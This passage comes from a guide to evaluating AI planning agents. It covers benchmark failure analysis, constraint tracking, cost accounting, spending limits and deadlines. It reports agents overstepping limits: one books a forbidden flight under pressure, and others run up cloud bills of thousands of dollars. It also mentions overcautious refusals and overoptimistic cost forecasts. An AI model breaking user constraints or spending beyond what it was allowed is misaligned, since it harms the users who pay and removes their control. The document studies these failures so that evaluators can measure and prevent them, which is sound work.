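Zhao and colleagues sorted failures in a similar way. *PlanningBench* has 467 test problems, such as hiring plans and staff schedules, and each problem states all the information needed. GPT-5.4 met 92.4% of the conditions on average but solved only 63.2% of the problems completely. Wrong calculations or assignments were the main cause of 65.5% of its failures. Omitted constraints accounted for 15.1% and losing track of the state for 11.3%, while the rest were mostly problems with format or missing explanations. Wrong calculations or assignments were also the most common main cause for the ten other models, at 61–84% of their failures.

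The category includes errors in scheduling, allocation and logic as well as addition, so these shares don't mean that most failures are addition errors. A timetable with two overlapping meetings, for example, probably belongs there too. Each failure got only one main label, which hides secondary causes.

The error analysis for DEEPPLANNING instead points to choices that don't fit together. In Claude Opus 4.5's 80 failed travel runs, Zhang and colleagues counted 86 violations of implicit constraints and 101 failures to fit choices together, such as overlapping activities or the same type of restaurant day after day. They counted another 52 failures of the second kind in 60 failed shopping runs.

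The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because an overlap could count as a wrong assignment in one and a failure to coordinate in the other. The tasks also differ, since a *PlanningBench* problem doesn't require the model to look anything up. In DEEPPLANNING, Claude sometimes didn't look up the travel times between attractions, especially when there were many attractions. It also sometimes found the right fact but wrote down a different one, such as listing a price of 100 yuan as 150.

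Comparing several complete plans seems to help with choices that fail in combination. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B explore different sequences of decisions on DEEPPLANNING. They recorded how well each group of choices worked, so that a flight and hotel that broke the budget in one attempt would count against that pair in the next. The share of fully correct travel plans rose from 10.4% to 33.8% without any change to the model, so a single attempt had often missed a valid combination that the model could find.

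A developer can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and running the task again. If the total is wrong, the developer could give the agent a calculator. If the agent seems to have forgotten the budget, the developer could repeat the limit just before the agent writes its final plan. If the plan still costs $5,400 after the reminder, the overspending probably has another cause.

### Constraints lost during a long run

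Agents sometimes break a constraint after learning about it. In *AdaPlanBench*, a simulated user reveals constraints as the agent breaks them. Liu and colleagues counted an average of 0.3 repeated violations of world constraints and 0.5 of user constraints per task. About 18% of tasks ended early because the agent was breaking no new constraints but still hadn't produced a valid plan. GPT-5 had fewer repeated violations than most models, with about 0.2 of each kind per task.

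These conversations averaged only four to six turns, so the agents probably still had access to the earlier feedback. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a longer conversation exceeds that limit, the surrounding program may drop old messages or replace them with a summary. If the summary says "planning a two-week trip to India" and leaves out the $5,000 budget, the agent can no longer take the budget into account.

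There is some evidence that agents lose track of constraints as a conversation goes on. In *Trip+* (2026), where travelers change their requests over several turns, agents often failed to keep to earlier requirements. *HiMAP-Travel* describes a similar problem, called constraint drift, in which an agent overspends on the first day and attends less to the budget as its record of the trip gets longer. The system's shared record of spending is meant to prevent this, because the model no longer has to remember the remaining balance.

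None of these results isolates the effect of shortening a conversation. To measure it, an evaluator could take runs that are about to be summarized, continue each one twice, once with the full history and once with the summary, and compare how often the two versions break an early constraint. For a single failed run, it is enough to find the last model input that still contained the constraint. If the constraint disappeared before the agent chose the hotels, the fault lies with the program that manages the conversation, and a better model may not fix it.

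### Constraints given up to reach the goal

An agent can also remember a constraint and break it anyway. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. The agent searched the trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it decided that the urgency justified an exception and booked a flight. When the request left out the urgent wording, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

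Jiang and Tang compared five models under low and high pressure, using travel, web and tool-use tasks and a medical scenario. They measured the average share of constraints met at each step, and separately the share of runs that reached the goal, whether or not the agent broke a rule on the way. (For impossible tasks, a justified refusal counted as success.)

| Model | Constraints met, low → high pressure | Goal reached, low → high pressure |
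|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% → 54.5% | 60.9% → 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% → 46.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% → 39.7% | 48.1% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% → 32.8% | 12.2% → 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% → 32.2% | 13.1% → 9.2% |

An evaluator who measured only whether GPT-4o reached the goal would have concluded that pressure improved the model. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents break constraints to reach the goal, and GPT-4o's results fit that. But only two of the five models reached the goal more often under pressure, and Llama's gain was small. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on both measures, which looks more like ordinary failure on harder tasks. Jiang and Tang created pressure partly by adding strict rules that conflicted with the request, so some of the drop may come from the rules themselves.

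Asking GPT-4o to review its plan for violations did not help. Its constraint score fell by 18.0 points under pressure with the review and 16.6 without it. Hiding the urgency and tool failures from the part of the system that made decisions reduced Gemini's drop from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *AGENTIC PRESSURE*, followed in September with the same headline figures, so it isn't an independent confirmation. What it adds is a simple model of the decision. An agent prefers the action a with the lowest value of

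P × f(a) + λ × v(a)

Here f(a) is the agent's estimate of the chance that the action will fail to reach the goal, and v(a) is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The weight λ is the penalty for breaking a rule. The pressure P rises with the amount of work left and the urgency of the request, and also as time or money runs out. It follows that the agent breaks the rule when

P × (f(comply) − f(break)) > λ

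If complying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to work, this becomes P > λ. The researchers present the equations as a way to think about the problem, since nobody can measure P or λ directly.

The model suggests letting the agent count an honest refusal as a success. Complying is then no longer certain to fail, so the left side shrinks. This fits Matter's experiment with the missing software package, in which an agent with a clear way to stop and report the problem never faked anything.

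All five models in the pressure studies are old. GPT-5.6 correctly refused almost all the infeasible requests in TREK, which suggests that newer models give in less readily, but TREK was not designed to pressure agents into breaking a rule. An evaluator can use the trip to India to test whether an agent gives in to pressure, by setting the budget just below the lowest possible price and having the traveler write that they must be in Delhi for their sister's wedding.

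### Why one run per task is too few

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next. If one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task, you can't distinguish them by running each task once, because both will pass about 60%.

With four runs per task, the first agent still succeeds every time on 60% of tasks. The second succeeds in all four runs on only about 13% of tasks (0.6⁴), but at least once on about 97% (1 − 0.4⁴). A traveler who will run the agent once and buy whatever it proposes should look at the average success rate, which is 60% for both. Someone with a reliable checker could run the second agent four times and keep a plan that passes. A company that has to give the same answer to the same request every time would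 be better off with the first agent.

Published figures don't all use the same rule. DEEPPLANNING's results are averages over four runs, while Pu and colleagues, in their study of clarifying questions, counted a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. If c of n runs succeed on a task, the chance that k runs picked from them all succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For a task with three successes in four runs, the chance that two of the runs both succeeded is 3/6, or 50%.

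Repeated runs also show which differences between agents are too small to trust. Tian and colleagues ran small models on DEEPPLANNING four times in each configuration. The standard deviation between runs was typically 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the difference between two averages of four runs, twice the standard error is 2 × 0.023 × √(2/4), or about 0.033, and they treated differences below 0.035 as noise. With one run each, the same calculation gives about 0.065. They also found that the average for an unchanged configuration could shift by as much as 0.05 from one night to another, so it is safer to run compared agents at the same time.

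More runs can't make up for too few tasks. If 35% of plans pass on 120 tasks, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks can be up to 8.5 percentage points either way, however many times the agent repeats them. Android Developers give a range of 13.3 to 42.0 for GPT-6 Astra's score of 28.0 on only 30 tasks, and that range includes the scores of several lower-ranked models.

Repeated runs also help find the cause of a failure. If the agent leaves out the visa in all four runs, something in its instructions or habits is probably responsible, and a reminder might fix it. If it leaves out the visa once, double-books an afternoon once and passes twice, no single fix will do much, and checking every plan before the traveler pays is likely to help more.

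## Checking money: what the plan costs and what the agent spends

A plan's stated total can be wrong even if the agent adds correctly, because the agent also chooses which costs to include. Suppose it returns a trip to India with a total of $4,850, which is $150 under the limit. The evaluator then prices the same trip from the airline's, hotels' and government's own figures:

| Item | In the plan | From the source |
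|---|---|---|
| Flights | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Checked bags | not listed | $155 |
| Hotels, 13 nights | $1,950 | $1,950 |
| Hotel taxes | not listed | $195 |
| Visa | not listed | $80 |
| Transport within India | $650 | $650 |
| Tickets and guides | $400 | $400 |
| Food, 14 days at $25 | $350 | $350 |
| **Total** | **$4,850** | **$5,280** |

The trip costs $280 more than the limit, or 5.6%. A calculator wouldn't have helped the agent, because the sum in the plan is right. A checker that added up the plan's own prices would also get $4,850 and pass the trip.

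To find the missing $430, the checker has to look up the price of every booking. It also needs a list of the costs any such trip has, written without looking at the plan. Most of that list is in the earlier definition of the trip's total cost.

In their TREK benchmark, Qi and colleagues score plans using the database's prices, not the agent's. An agent may round a price while planning, but it can't get under the budget by understating the price of a room. They also set each task's budget with the cost model they use for scoring, so that a plan can't fail only because the two calculations counted different things.

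Small omissions matter when budgets are tight. In TREK's solvable tasks, the median budget is 10% above the lowest possible cost. The $430 in the example is 8% of the trip's true cost, so overlooking that much would use up most of a 10% margin.

If the source has no price for something, the checker can use a low and a high estimate, but it shouldn't count the item as zero. The plan passes if the total with the high estimate fits the budget, and fails if the total with the low estimate doesn't. For example, if the other costs come to $4,900 and the bag fee is between $60 and $150, the total is between $4,960 and $5,050. If the budget falls between those totals, the verdict should be "unknown" until somebody finds out the fee.

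### How much to penalize a small overspend

Under a hard limit, the $5,280 trip scores 0. TREK's budget score falls gradually:

score = exp(−4 × overspend)

The overspend is the excess as a share of the budget, so here it is 280 / 5,000, or 0.056. On a $5,000 budget, the two rules give these scores:

| Cost of the trip | Overspend | TREK's budget score | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
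| $5,001 | 0.02% | 0.999 | 0 |
| $5,280 | 5.6% | 0.80 | 0 |
| $6,250 | 25% | 0.37 | 0 |
| $7,500 | 50% | 0.14 | 0 |

The hard limit is right if the traveler has no more money to spend. With a prepaid card holding $5,000, the last booking will fail whether the traveler is $1 or $2,500 short. The hard limit is also right if the agent makes the payments itself, because nobody could object to the extra $280 before it was spent.

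A graded score makes more sense when the user could raise the budget slightly, or when partial credit is useful anyway, for example because a person will trim the plan before buying anything.

The average graded score can mislead in the same way as a per-constraint score. Ten plans at $5,280 each would average 0.80, though the traveler couldn't afford any of them. Eight plans within the budget and two extremely expensive ones would average about the same.

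The choice of 4 in the formula is also a judgment about how much overspending matters. With that value, the score drops to one half when a trip is 17.3% over budget, so a $5,866 trip counts as half as good as one within the budget. If the traveler thought a $5,250 trip was only half as good, the number should be about 14.

TREK uses both rules, because a task counts as perfect only if it gets full marks for the budget. Even the looser cutoff of 0.95 that Qi and colleagues tried would allow an overspend of only about $64 on this trip. The traveler's limit is hard, so the $5,280 plan fails. The evaluator can record the 0.80 score next to that verdict to show that the plan may be easy to fix.

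### What to count in the run budget

The traveler also set a run budget of $10 for the agent's own work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, use a simple formula for agents that search the web:

run cost = token cost + (calls to tool 1 × its price) + … + (calls to tool K × its price)

Other agents have more ways to spend money. They may rent computers or start *sub-agents*, which are further agents that each do part of the work. A full account covers all of these:

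| Expense | What to record | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | New input, repeated input and output, each at its own price | The model reads the earlier conversation again at every step |
| Paid tool calls | The number of calls to each tool and the price per call | Some providers charge for a search that finds nothing |
| Rented machines | Hours from start to shutdown, plus data transfer | A machine keeps costing money after the agent stops |
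| Sub-agents | All their tokens, calls and machines | Their spending may be in separate trajectories |
| Retries | Every attempt, including failed ones | The surrounding program may repeat a call without telling the agent |

Rereading the conversation at every step can easily cost more than the text the model writes. Suppose a run starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each of its 40 steps adds 2,000 tokens, 500 of them written by the model. The model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 7,000 at the second and 83,000 at the last, for a total of 1.76 million, and it writes 20,000. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the input costs $5.28 and the output costs 30 cents.

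Providers usually charge less for input that the model has already read, which they keep in a *cache*. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price, the input in this run costs about 75 cents, still more than the output. Doubling the run from 40 steps to 80 nearly quadruples the input, to 6.72 million tokens.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching, and that the agents used orders of magnitude more tokens than a chat does. A few runs used far more tokens than the rest. The agents also predicted their own token use before starting, but their predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with their actual use.

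Some of the cost depends on how the user describes the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared different ways of specifying coding tasks and found that careful wording could substantially reduce token use on some of them. It also predicted a new task's cost from a cheap trial. Running such a trial would be sensible before setting a run budget.

### Why scores and averages hide overruns

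A benchmark that reports only accuracy doesn't show what the answers cost. In TREK, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.7 produced almost the same share of perfect plans, 12.0% and 11.8%, but Gemma used 203,000 tokens per task and GLM used 105,000. Using more tokens didn't reliably produce better plans. GPT-5.6 had by far the best result with 46,000 tokens per task, while Nova-2-Lite used 324,000 and got 2.6%.

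TREK also has an efficiency score, which compares the number of tool calls with the minimum a task needs. An agent that makes nine calls where six would do loses 30 points out of 100. Skipping half of the necessary searches halves the score, because a plan that the agent never researched isn't efficient. There is a further penalty for using far too many tokens. The score is useful for comparing agents, but a traveler can't tell from a score of 90 whether a run stayed under $10.

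Average cost has the same weakness, especially when a few runs are very expensive. If 99 runs cost 50 cents each and one costs $200, the average is about $2.50, well within a limit of $10 per run. An evaluator should therefore compare each run with its limit and report the share of runs that went over and the size of the largest overrun.

The cost per valid plan is worth reporting too. An agent that costs 40 cents a run and produces a valid plan 20% of the time costs $2.00 per valid plan. An agent that costs $1.20 a run but succeeds 80% of the time costs less, at $1.50 per valid plan.

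### Do agents keep to a budget they know about?

In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents answer requests by calling online services. Each task had a budget of 50 units and a choice of 20 tools. They set each tool's price at random between 5 and 50 units per call, so the budget covered fewer than two calls at the average price. Answers that cost more than the budget got no credit.

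They tested two small models under several conditions. In one, the agent knew nothing about costs. In another, it received the prices and a running account of its spending. In the others, a program outside the model stopped it from overspending:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 mini: runs within budget | Average cost | Tasks solved | GPT-5 nano: runs within budget | Average cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
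| No cost information | 34.5% | 102.1 | 19.1% | 24.7% | 145.8 | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 67.2% | 43.4 | 30.9% | 87.6% | 38.1 | 48.5% |
| Search that drops over-budget options | 100% | 35.2 | 44.9% | 100% | 35.6 | 57.2% |
| INTENT, the researchers' method | 100% | 24.9 | 63.8% | 100% | 29.2 | 76.0% |

When GPT-4.1 mini could see the prices, it spent an average of 43.4 against a budget of 50, but 32.8% of its runs went over the budget. Someone who saw only the average would have wrongly concluded that it could keep to a limit.

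GPT-5 nano exceeded the budget less often, which the researchers attributed to excessive caution. It solved 59% of the tasks solvable within the budget, compared with 93% under INTENT.

INTENT checks each tool call before it runs. A second model predicts the rest of the run, assuming every call succeeds. INTENT then divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success, because an agent tends to retry a call until it succeeds. Suppose 50 units are left, and the agent plans a call that costs 20 with an 80% chance of success and another that costs 15 with a 50% chance. The list prices add up to 35, but the expected cost is 20 / 0.8 + 15 / 0.5 = 55, so INTENT would block the first call and show the agent the forecast so it could look for a cheaper route. A setting lets the developer scale the estimate down and accept more risk.

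INTENT blocks any call that costs more than the money left, and this rule alone keeps the agent within the budget. The forecast helps the agent avoid spending most of its money on a route it can't afford to finish, which is probably why INTENT solved more tasks than the simpler methods.

INTENT saved money on tools by using more tokens, 1.7 times as many as the agent without cost information for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.4 times as many for GPT-5 nano. The budget didn't include tokens, which is reasonable if one call to a financial database costs several dollars, but with cheap tools the checking could cost more than it saves. Another limitation is that the prices were random, while the more expensive of two real data services is often better.

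Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a gentler aid with search agents. Their *Budget Tracker* adds a short note after each tool result, with the number of searches and page visits the agent has used and the number it has left. They tried it on BrowseComp, a set of questions that take persistent searching to answer. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Agent | Limit per tool | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
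|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 calls | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| Ordinary | 30 calls | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| Ordinary | 100 calls | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| With Budget Tracker | 10 calls | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

An agent with the tracker was about as accurate as an ordinary agent with a limit ten times higher, and it cost 31% less. The ordinary agent could make up to 100 searches but made only 14 on average, stopping because it believed it had an answer or was stuck. Reminding an agent of its budget can therefore lead it to spend more when that is worthwhile.

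The full system, BATS, plans its searches around the remaining calls and checks each proposed answer before deciding whether to continue, change direction or start again. With a limit of 100 calls per tool, it answered 24.6% of the questions correctly. The ordinary agent answered 12.6% correctly, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because BATS keeps making new attempts until its budget runs out. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS also beat an agent that used the same number of calls on repeated attempts and took the most common answer.

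These results are consistent with the overruns of GPT-4.1 mini, because the agents in the BATS experiments couldn't overrun: the program ended the run when any tool reached its limit. The tracker helped the agents use their calls better, but it wasn't needed to stop them. All the models in both studies are now old or small, so newer agents may well keep to a stated budget more often. An evaluator should measure how often the agent in question does so.

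### Do agents warn that the budget won't be enough?

An agent that expects to run out of money could tell the user before it has spent most of the budget. Lin and colleagues tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could predict what they would need on a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and their warehouse simulation. They recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it to the same model up to each step and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model had to give a range or declare the task impossible.

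On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and task, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Models that completed more tasks weren't much better at estimating costs.

The warnings were still useful when they came. Stopping a run at the model's first warning that it was impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which also gave the most false alarms, in 6.6% of the cases where the run went on to succeed.

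Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 40 of them fail. If early stopping saves half the cost of the failures, it saves $40. If it also ends three runs that would have succeeded, it pays off only if each of those successes is worth less than about $13. A good plan for a trip to India is worth far more than that, so the traveler would do better to let the agent continue up to the limit.

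Agents in the experiment had to give an estimate at every step, so the results don't show whether an agent would warn the user without being asked. The estimates also didn't count toward the budget, though in practice each one would use tokens.

For money, a simple projection was often about as accurate as the models. If a warehouse run had spent C after k of its T turns, the projected remaining spending was (C / k) × T − C. A program can calculate this for any agent. If the traveler's agent has spent $6 in 30 steps and usually needs 60, the projection is about $6 more, and the agent should warn the traveler now. The projection is probably too low, because later steps cost more as the conversation grows.

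Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions for the puzzle. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run could succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but after further training its cost ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. When they trained models on one task and tested them on another, most of the improvement disappeared. A developer who wants reliable warnings will probably have to train or test the model on the actual job.

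### Two overruns from 2026

DN42 is a hobby network where volunteers practice the internet's routing techniques. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an AI agent that asked the network's administrators on May 9, 2026, to register it so it could index the network. The agent's operator had given it a key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers by the hour, and a deadline the following week, when the key would expire. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30.

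InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity. The agent then reran its setup template several times, and each run created another copy of everything. Participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The operator noticed the spending only when the charge reached their card.

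The agent's proposed setup was too expensive even before anything went wrong in the run, so an evaluator could have caught the problem by pricing the draft plan. The repeated copies were a separate fault that no check of the draft would have found. A limit on total spending would have capped the cost of both. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, but the evaluator should record the full $6,531, because the next user may not get a discount.

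The second overrun was much faster. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, summarizes a case he attributes to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Mandiant, Google's security company. A financial firm's agent was looking for anomalies in the firm's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the problem, making more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in charges. It also disrupted live transactions, though no attacker was involved.

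Those figures work out to about $3.30 per call, with at least 250 calls and $830 spent per minute. No single call would have looked alarming, but a limit of 20 attempts on the same record would have stopped the loop at about $67. Churchill's account is second-hand, so its details may be unreliable, but this kind of failure is familiar, and programmers have long capped retries to prevent it.

### Instructions, alerts and enforced limits

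Users often say that an agent "has a $10 budget" without saying what happens at $10. There are three common arrangements:

- **Instruction:** the prompt tells the agent to spend at most $10. If it spends more, nothing stops it.
- **Alert:** a person gets a message when recorded spending passes $10. The agent continues until somebody acts.
- **Enforced limit:** a program outside the model refuses any purchase that could take the total above $10.

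GPT-4.1 mini overspent in 32.8% of runs, so an instruction may not keep an agent within its budget. The instruction is still worth including, because an agent that knows its budget can plan around it.

An alert's usefulness depends on how quickly the spending appears in the records and how quickly a person responds. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS can also act automatically when a budget is exceeded, but it relies on the same delayed data, so the money has already been spent. At its rate of spending, the accounting agent would have spent another $8,300 even if an alert had arrived and someone had responded within ten minutes.

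Tom's Hardware reports a related case at Google Cloud. A customer with a $7 budget got a bill of about $18,000 after an attacker sent some 60,000 requests through a forgotten public service. By the time the budget alert arrived the next morning, Google had charged A$10,000 to the customer's card. The spending also passed a $1,400 cap. The delay would be just as harmful with a runaway agent. A setting labeled "cap" may not stop spending in time, so the evaluator has to test it.

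Alerts can come sooner if they are triggered by actions instead of bills. According to InfoQ, AWS records the start of a new machine within minutes, while the cost may take a day to appear. The article also recommends giving each agent its own account that blocks it from renting expensive types of machine. This limits only the price of each machine, and the DN42 agent kept creating copies, so the account also needs a limit on how many machines can run at once and a time at which they shut down automatically.

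### How parallel calls get past a limit

Even a program that stops an agent at $10 can let the agent spend more if the program adds up the cost only after each call. Suppose the traveler's agent has spent $9.40 and has eight sub-agents, each about to make a call that costs 60 cents. Because $9.40 is below the limit, the program lets all eight calls start. When they finish, the total is $9.40 + 8 × $0.60 = $14.20, or 42% over the limit.

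Checking the price before each call doesn't solve this on its own. For each sub-agent, the program would calculate $9.40 + $0.60 = $10.00 and allow the call, because the other seven calls aren't in the records yet. In general, if n calls can run at once and each costs at most p, the total can exceed the limit by almost n × p. If calls run one at a time, the excess is less than the price of one call, which may be acceptable when calls are cheap.

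The solution is to reserve the money before the call starts:

```
RESERVE(call)
  call.most = highest possible cost of the call
  if spent + reserved + call.most > limit: return REFUSE
  reserved = reserved + call.most
  return ALLOW

SETTLE(call, actual_cost)
  reserved = reserved - call.most
  spent = spent + actual_cost
```

The program must finish one `RESERVE` before it starts another, or two calls could still claim the same money. In the example, the first sub-agent reserves the last 60 cents and the program refuses the other seven.

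A program can easily work out the highest possible cost of a language model call in advance, because it can count the input tokens and cap the output. At the prices used earlier, 100,000 tokens of new input cost 30 cents, and a cap of 20,000 output tokens adds at most another 30, so the program reserves 60 cents. If the model writes only 4,000 tokens, the call costs 36 cents, and `SETTLE` releases the remaining 24 for another call. For a rented machine, the program can reserve the hourly price multiplied by the hours until the automatic shutdown.

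All the sub-agents have to draw on one balance. If the main agent passes on "spend at most $10" to each of eight sub-agents, they can spend $80 in total without any of them exceeding its limit. Retries need reservations too, including those that the surrounding program makes automatically. TREK's program, for example, tries a failed model call up to five times, so a reservation for one attempt could be too small if the provider charges for failures.

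An enforced limit can also leave the traveler without a plan if the money runs out while the agent is still comparing hotels. To prevent this, the program could reserve $1 of the $10 for writing the final plan. Once the agent had spent $9, it would lose access to paid searches and have to write the plan from what it had found.

To test the limit, an evaluator can set it to $1, give the agent a paid tool that always fails, and start ten calls at once. The evaluator then checks the amount on the provider's bill, because the program's own records will miss any expense it wasn't set up to count.

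## Deciding what a late answer is worth

To score a late answer, an evaluator has to know how its value depends on when it arrives. A traveler can still use a plan if the agent spent $12 when its limit was $10, but a plan delivered at 17:20 instead of 17:00 may be useless because the held fare has expired. The same twenty minutes would hardly matter for a weekly report that people read over several days.

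### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models, because computers that control machines have to respond in time. *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (Liu and Layland, 1973) distinguishes "hard-real-time" systems, which must guarantee that every task finishes within a fixed time, from "soft-real-time" systems, where a statistical spread of response times is acceptable.

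In 1975 the engineer E. Douglas Jensen began describing each task by a curve that shows the value of finishing it at any given time. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, he devised the method to schedule a missile-defense radar's work and published it with Douglas Locke and Hide Tokuda in 1985.

Shin and Ramanathan, in *Real-Time Computing*, sort deadlines by what happens after they pass:

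| Deadline | What happens if the result is late | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The consequences can be catastrophic | A car's computer activates antilock braking too late, and the car spins |
| Firm | The result is useless, but no great harm follows | A grant proposal is finished the day after the funder's deadline |
| Soft | The result loses value gradually | A weekly report is due on Monday morning and arrives on Tuesday |

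Engineers don't all use "hard" the same way. In *Real-Time System Scheduling*, Audsley and Burns call a value curve "hard" if it drops to zero at the deadline, which Shin and Ramanathan would call "firm". Audsley and Burns draw a separate curve for safety-critical systems, where a late result does damage that grows with time.

The delivery deadline for the trip to India is a hard constraint because a plan that misses it fails. Shin and Ramanathan would call the deadline firm rather than hard, because if it is missed, the traveler loses a cheap fare but nobody gets hurt.

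Even "firm" describes this deadline only roughly. Suppose the held fare is $1,500 and the ordinary fare is $1,900. Once the hold expires, a plan that would have cost $4,900 costs $5,300, which is over the limit. A plan that would have cost $4,500 costs $4,900, so the traveler could still use it after replacing the flight. A late plan could also do harm if the traveler pays for nonrefundable rooms before noticing that the fare has gone.

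Audsley and Burns describe a mixed case with three deadlines. The result has full value until the first and some value until the second, and it does damage after the third. The weekly report might follow this pattern. It is most useful before Monday's meeting, still has some use until the next report replaces it, and could later mislead someone who mistakes its old figures for current ones.

### Planning time counts toward the deadline

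The time an agent spends planning reduces the time left to carry out the plan, so situated temporal planning requires the complete plan to be ready before its first action is due.

The planner therefore must calculate how late it can finish. For each step, it calculates the latest time the step can start and still leave enough time for everything that follows. The earliest of these times is the plan's *latest start time*. Suppose the traveler wants 20 minutes to read the plan, has to pay for the flight by 17:00 and has to book the rooms by 18:00. The traveler must start reading by 16:40, so the agent must deliver the plan by then.

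The same reasoning shows when to start the agent. Shin and Ramanathan define a task's *laxity* as the latest time it can start and still meet its deadline. If the agent takes up to three hours, the traveler has to start it by 13:40. Engineers use the worst-case running time for this calculation because many runs take longer than average, but even the worst-case estimate can be too low.

An agent with several possible plans also has to decide which one to work on. Elboher, Bensoussan and colleagues (2023), in *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution*, give an example in which this choice decides whether the agent can succeed at all. The agent has to reach terminal C of an airport within 30 minutes, and it has two unfinished plans:

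| | Train | Taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Known steps | Leaves in 6 minutes and takes 22 | 2 minutes to call and 20 to ride |
| Unknown last step | None (80%) or a 10-minute bus ride (20%) | Payment takes 1 minute (50%) or 10 minutes (50%) |
| Planning still needed | 8 minutes | 4 minutes (50%) or 8 minutes (50%) |

The train leaves two minutes before the train plan could be ready, so the agent can't take it if it has to finish a plan before acting on it. The taxi takes 23 minutes if payment is quick, so the agent would have to call it by minute 7. If payment is slow, the taxi takes 32 minutes and would be too late even if the agent called it immediately.

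The agent is certain to fail if it divides its planning time equally between the taxi plan and the train plan. Even four minutes of work on the taxi plan would then take until minute 8, which is one minute too late for the taxi and after the train has left.

The agent's best option is to ignore the train and spend all its time on the taxi plan. The agent then succeeds if planning takes four minutes and payment is quick, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

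If the agent can act before its plan is complete, it does much better. It works on the taxi plan for four minutes, and calls the taxi if the plan is ready and payment is quick. Otherwise, it boards the train at minute 6 and finishes planning on the way. The train arrives at minute 28, which is early enough unless the agent also needs the bus. The probability of success is now

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85

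An agent with only 25 minutes to reach the terminal would succeed half the time if it called a taxi immediately, but would have no chance if it planned first.

Coles and colleagues built this option into a working planner in 2024. It outputs a series of actions, each with the time t_i when the planner commits to it and the time t_{a_i} when it starts. The condition is now t_i ≤ t_{a_i}, so the planner must commit to each action by the time it starts but can leave later actions open. Actions already under way no longer count toward the latest start time. For example, once the traveler's agent has bought the flight, the next limit is the 18:00 deadline for rooms.

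An early action may rule out the only plan that would have worked. For example, boarding the train rules out taking the taxi. Coles and colleagues found that the 2023 model relied on overoptimistic estimates of success, so their planner acts early only if it has explored enough of what could follow and acting early seems to improve its chances by a set margin.

They tested the planner on simulated logistics tasks for one to three robots, varying the speed of the simulated processor. When the processor was slow, the planner solved more problems than one that had to finish planning before acting, but the advantage shrank as the processor got faster. They suggest that on a fast enough processor, planning first could even do better, because it avoids committing to a poor action. Similarly, an agent that usually finishes the India plan by noon has no reason to buy the fare early. If it is still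 comparing hotels at 16:55, buying may be the better risk, especially if the traveler can cancel the ticket.

### Why speed and quality can't be measured separately

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that evaluators can get a badly wrong result if they multiply how often an agent answers in time by how good its answers are.

One study covers automated laboratories, where an experiment continues while a language model decides what to do next. Some steps can't wait, such as a reaction that has to be stopped after 35 seconds. If no usable answer has arrived by the deadline, the laboratory's software carries out a *fallback action*, a default chosen in advance. In the study's experiments, the fallback is to reject the sample. An answer is therefore worth only as much as it improves on the fallback. A model that answers "reject" adds nothing, however quickly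 it answers, because the software would have rejected the sample anyway.

Let v be an answer's gain over the fallback, and let T be 1 if the answer arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. A late answer contributes nothing, so the average gain delivered is E[T × v]. Multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain gives E[T] × E[v]. The two results are equal only if T and v are uncorrelated.

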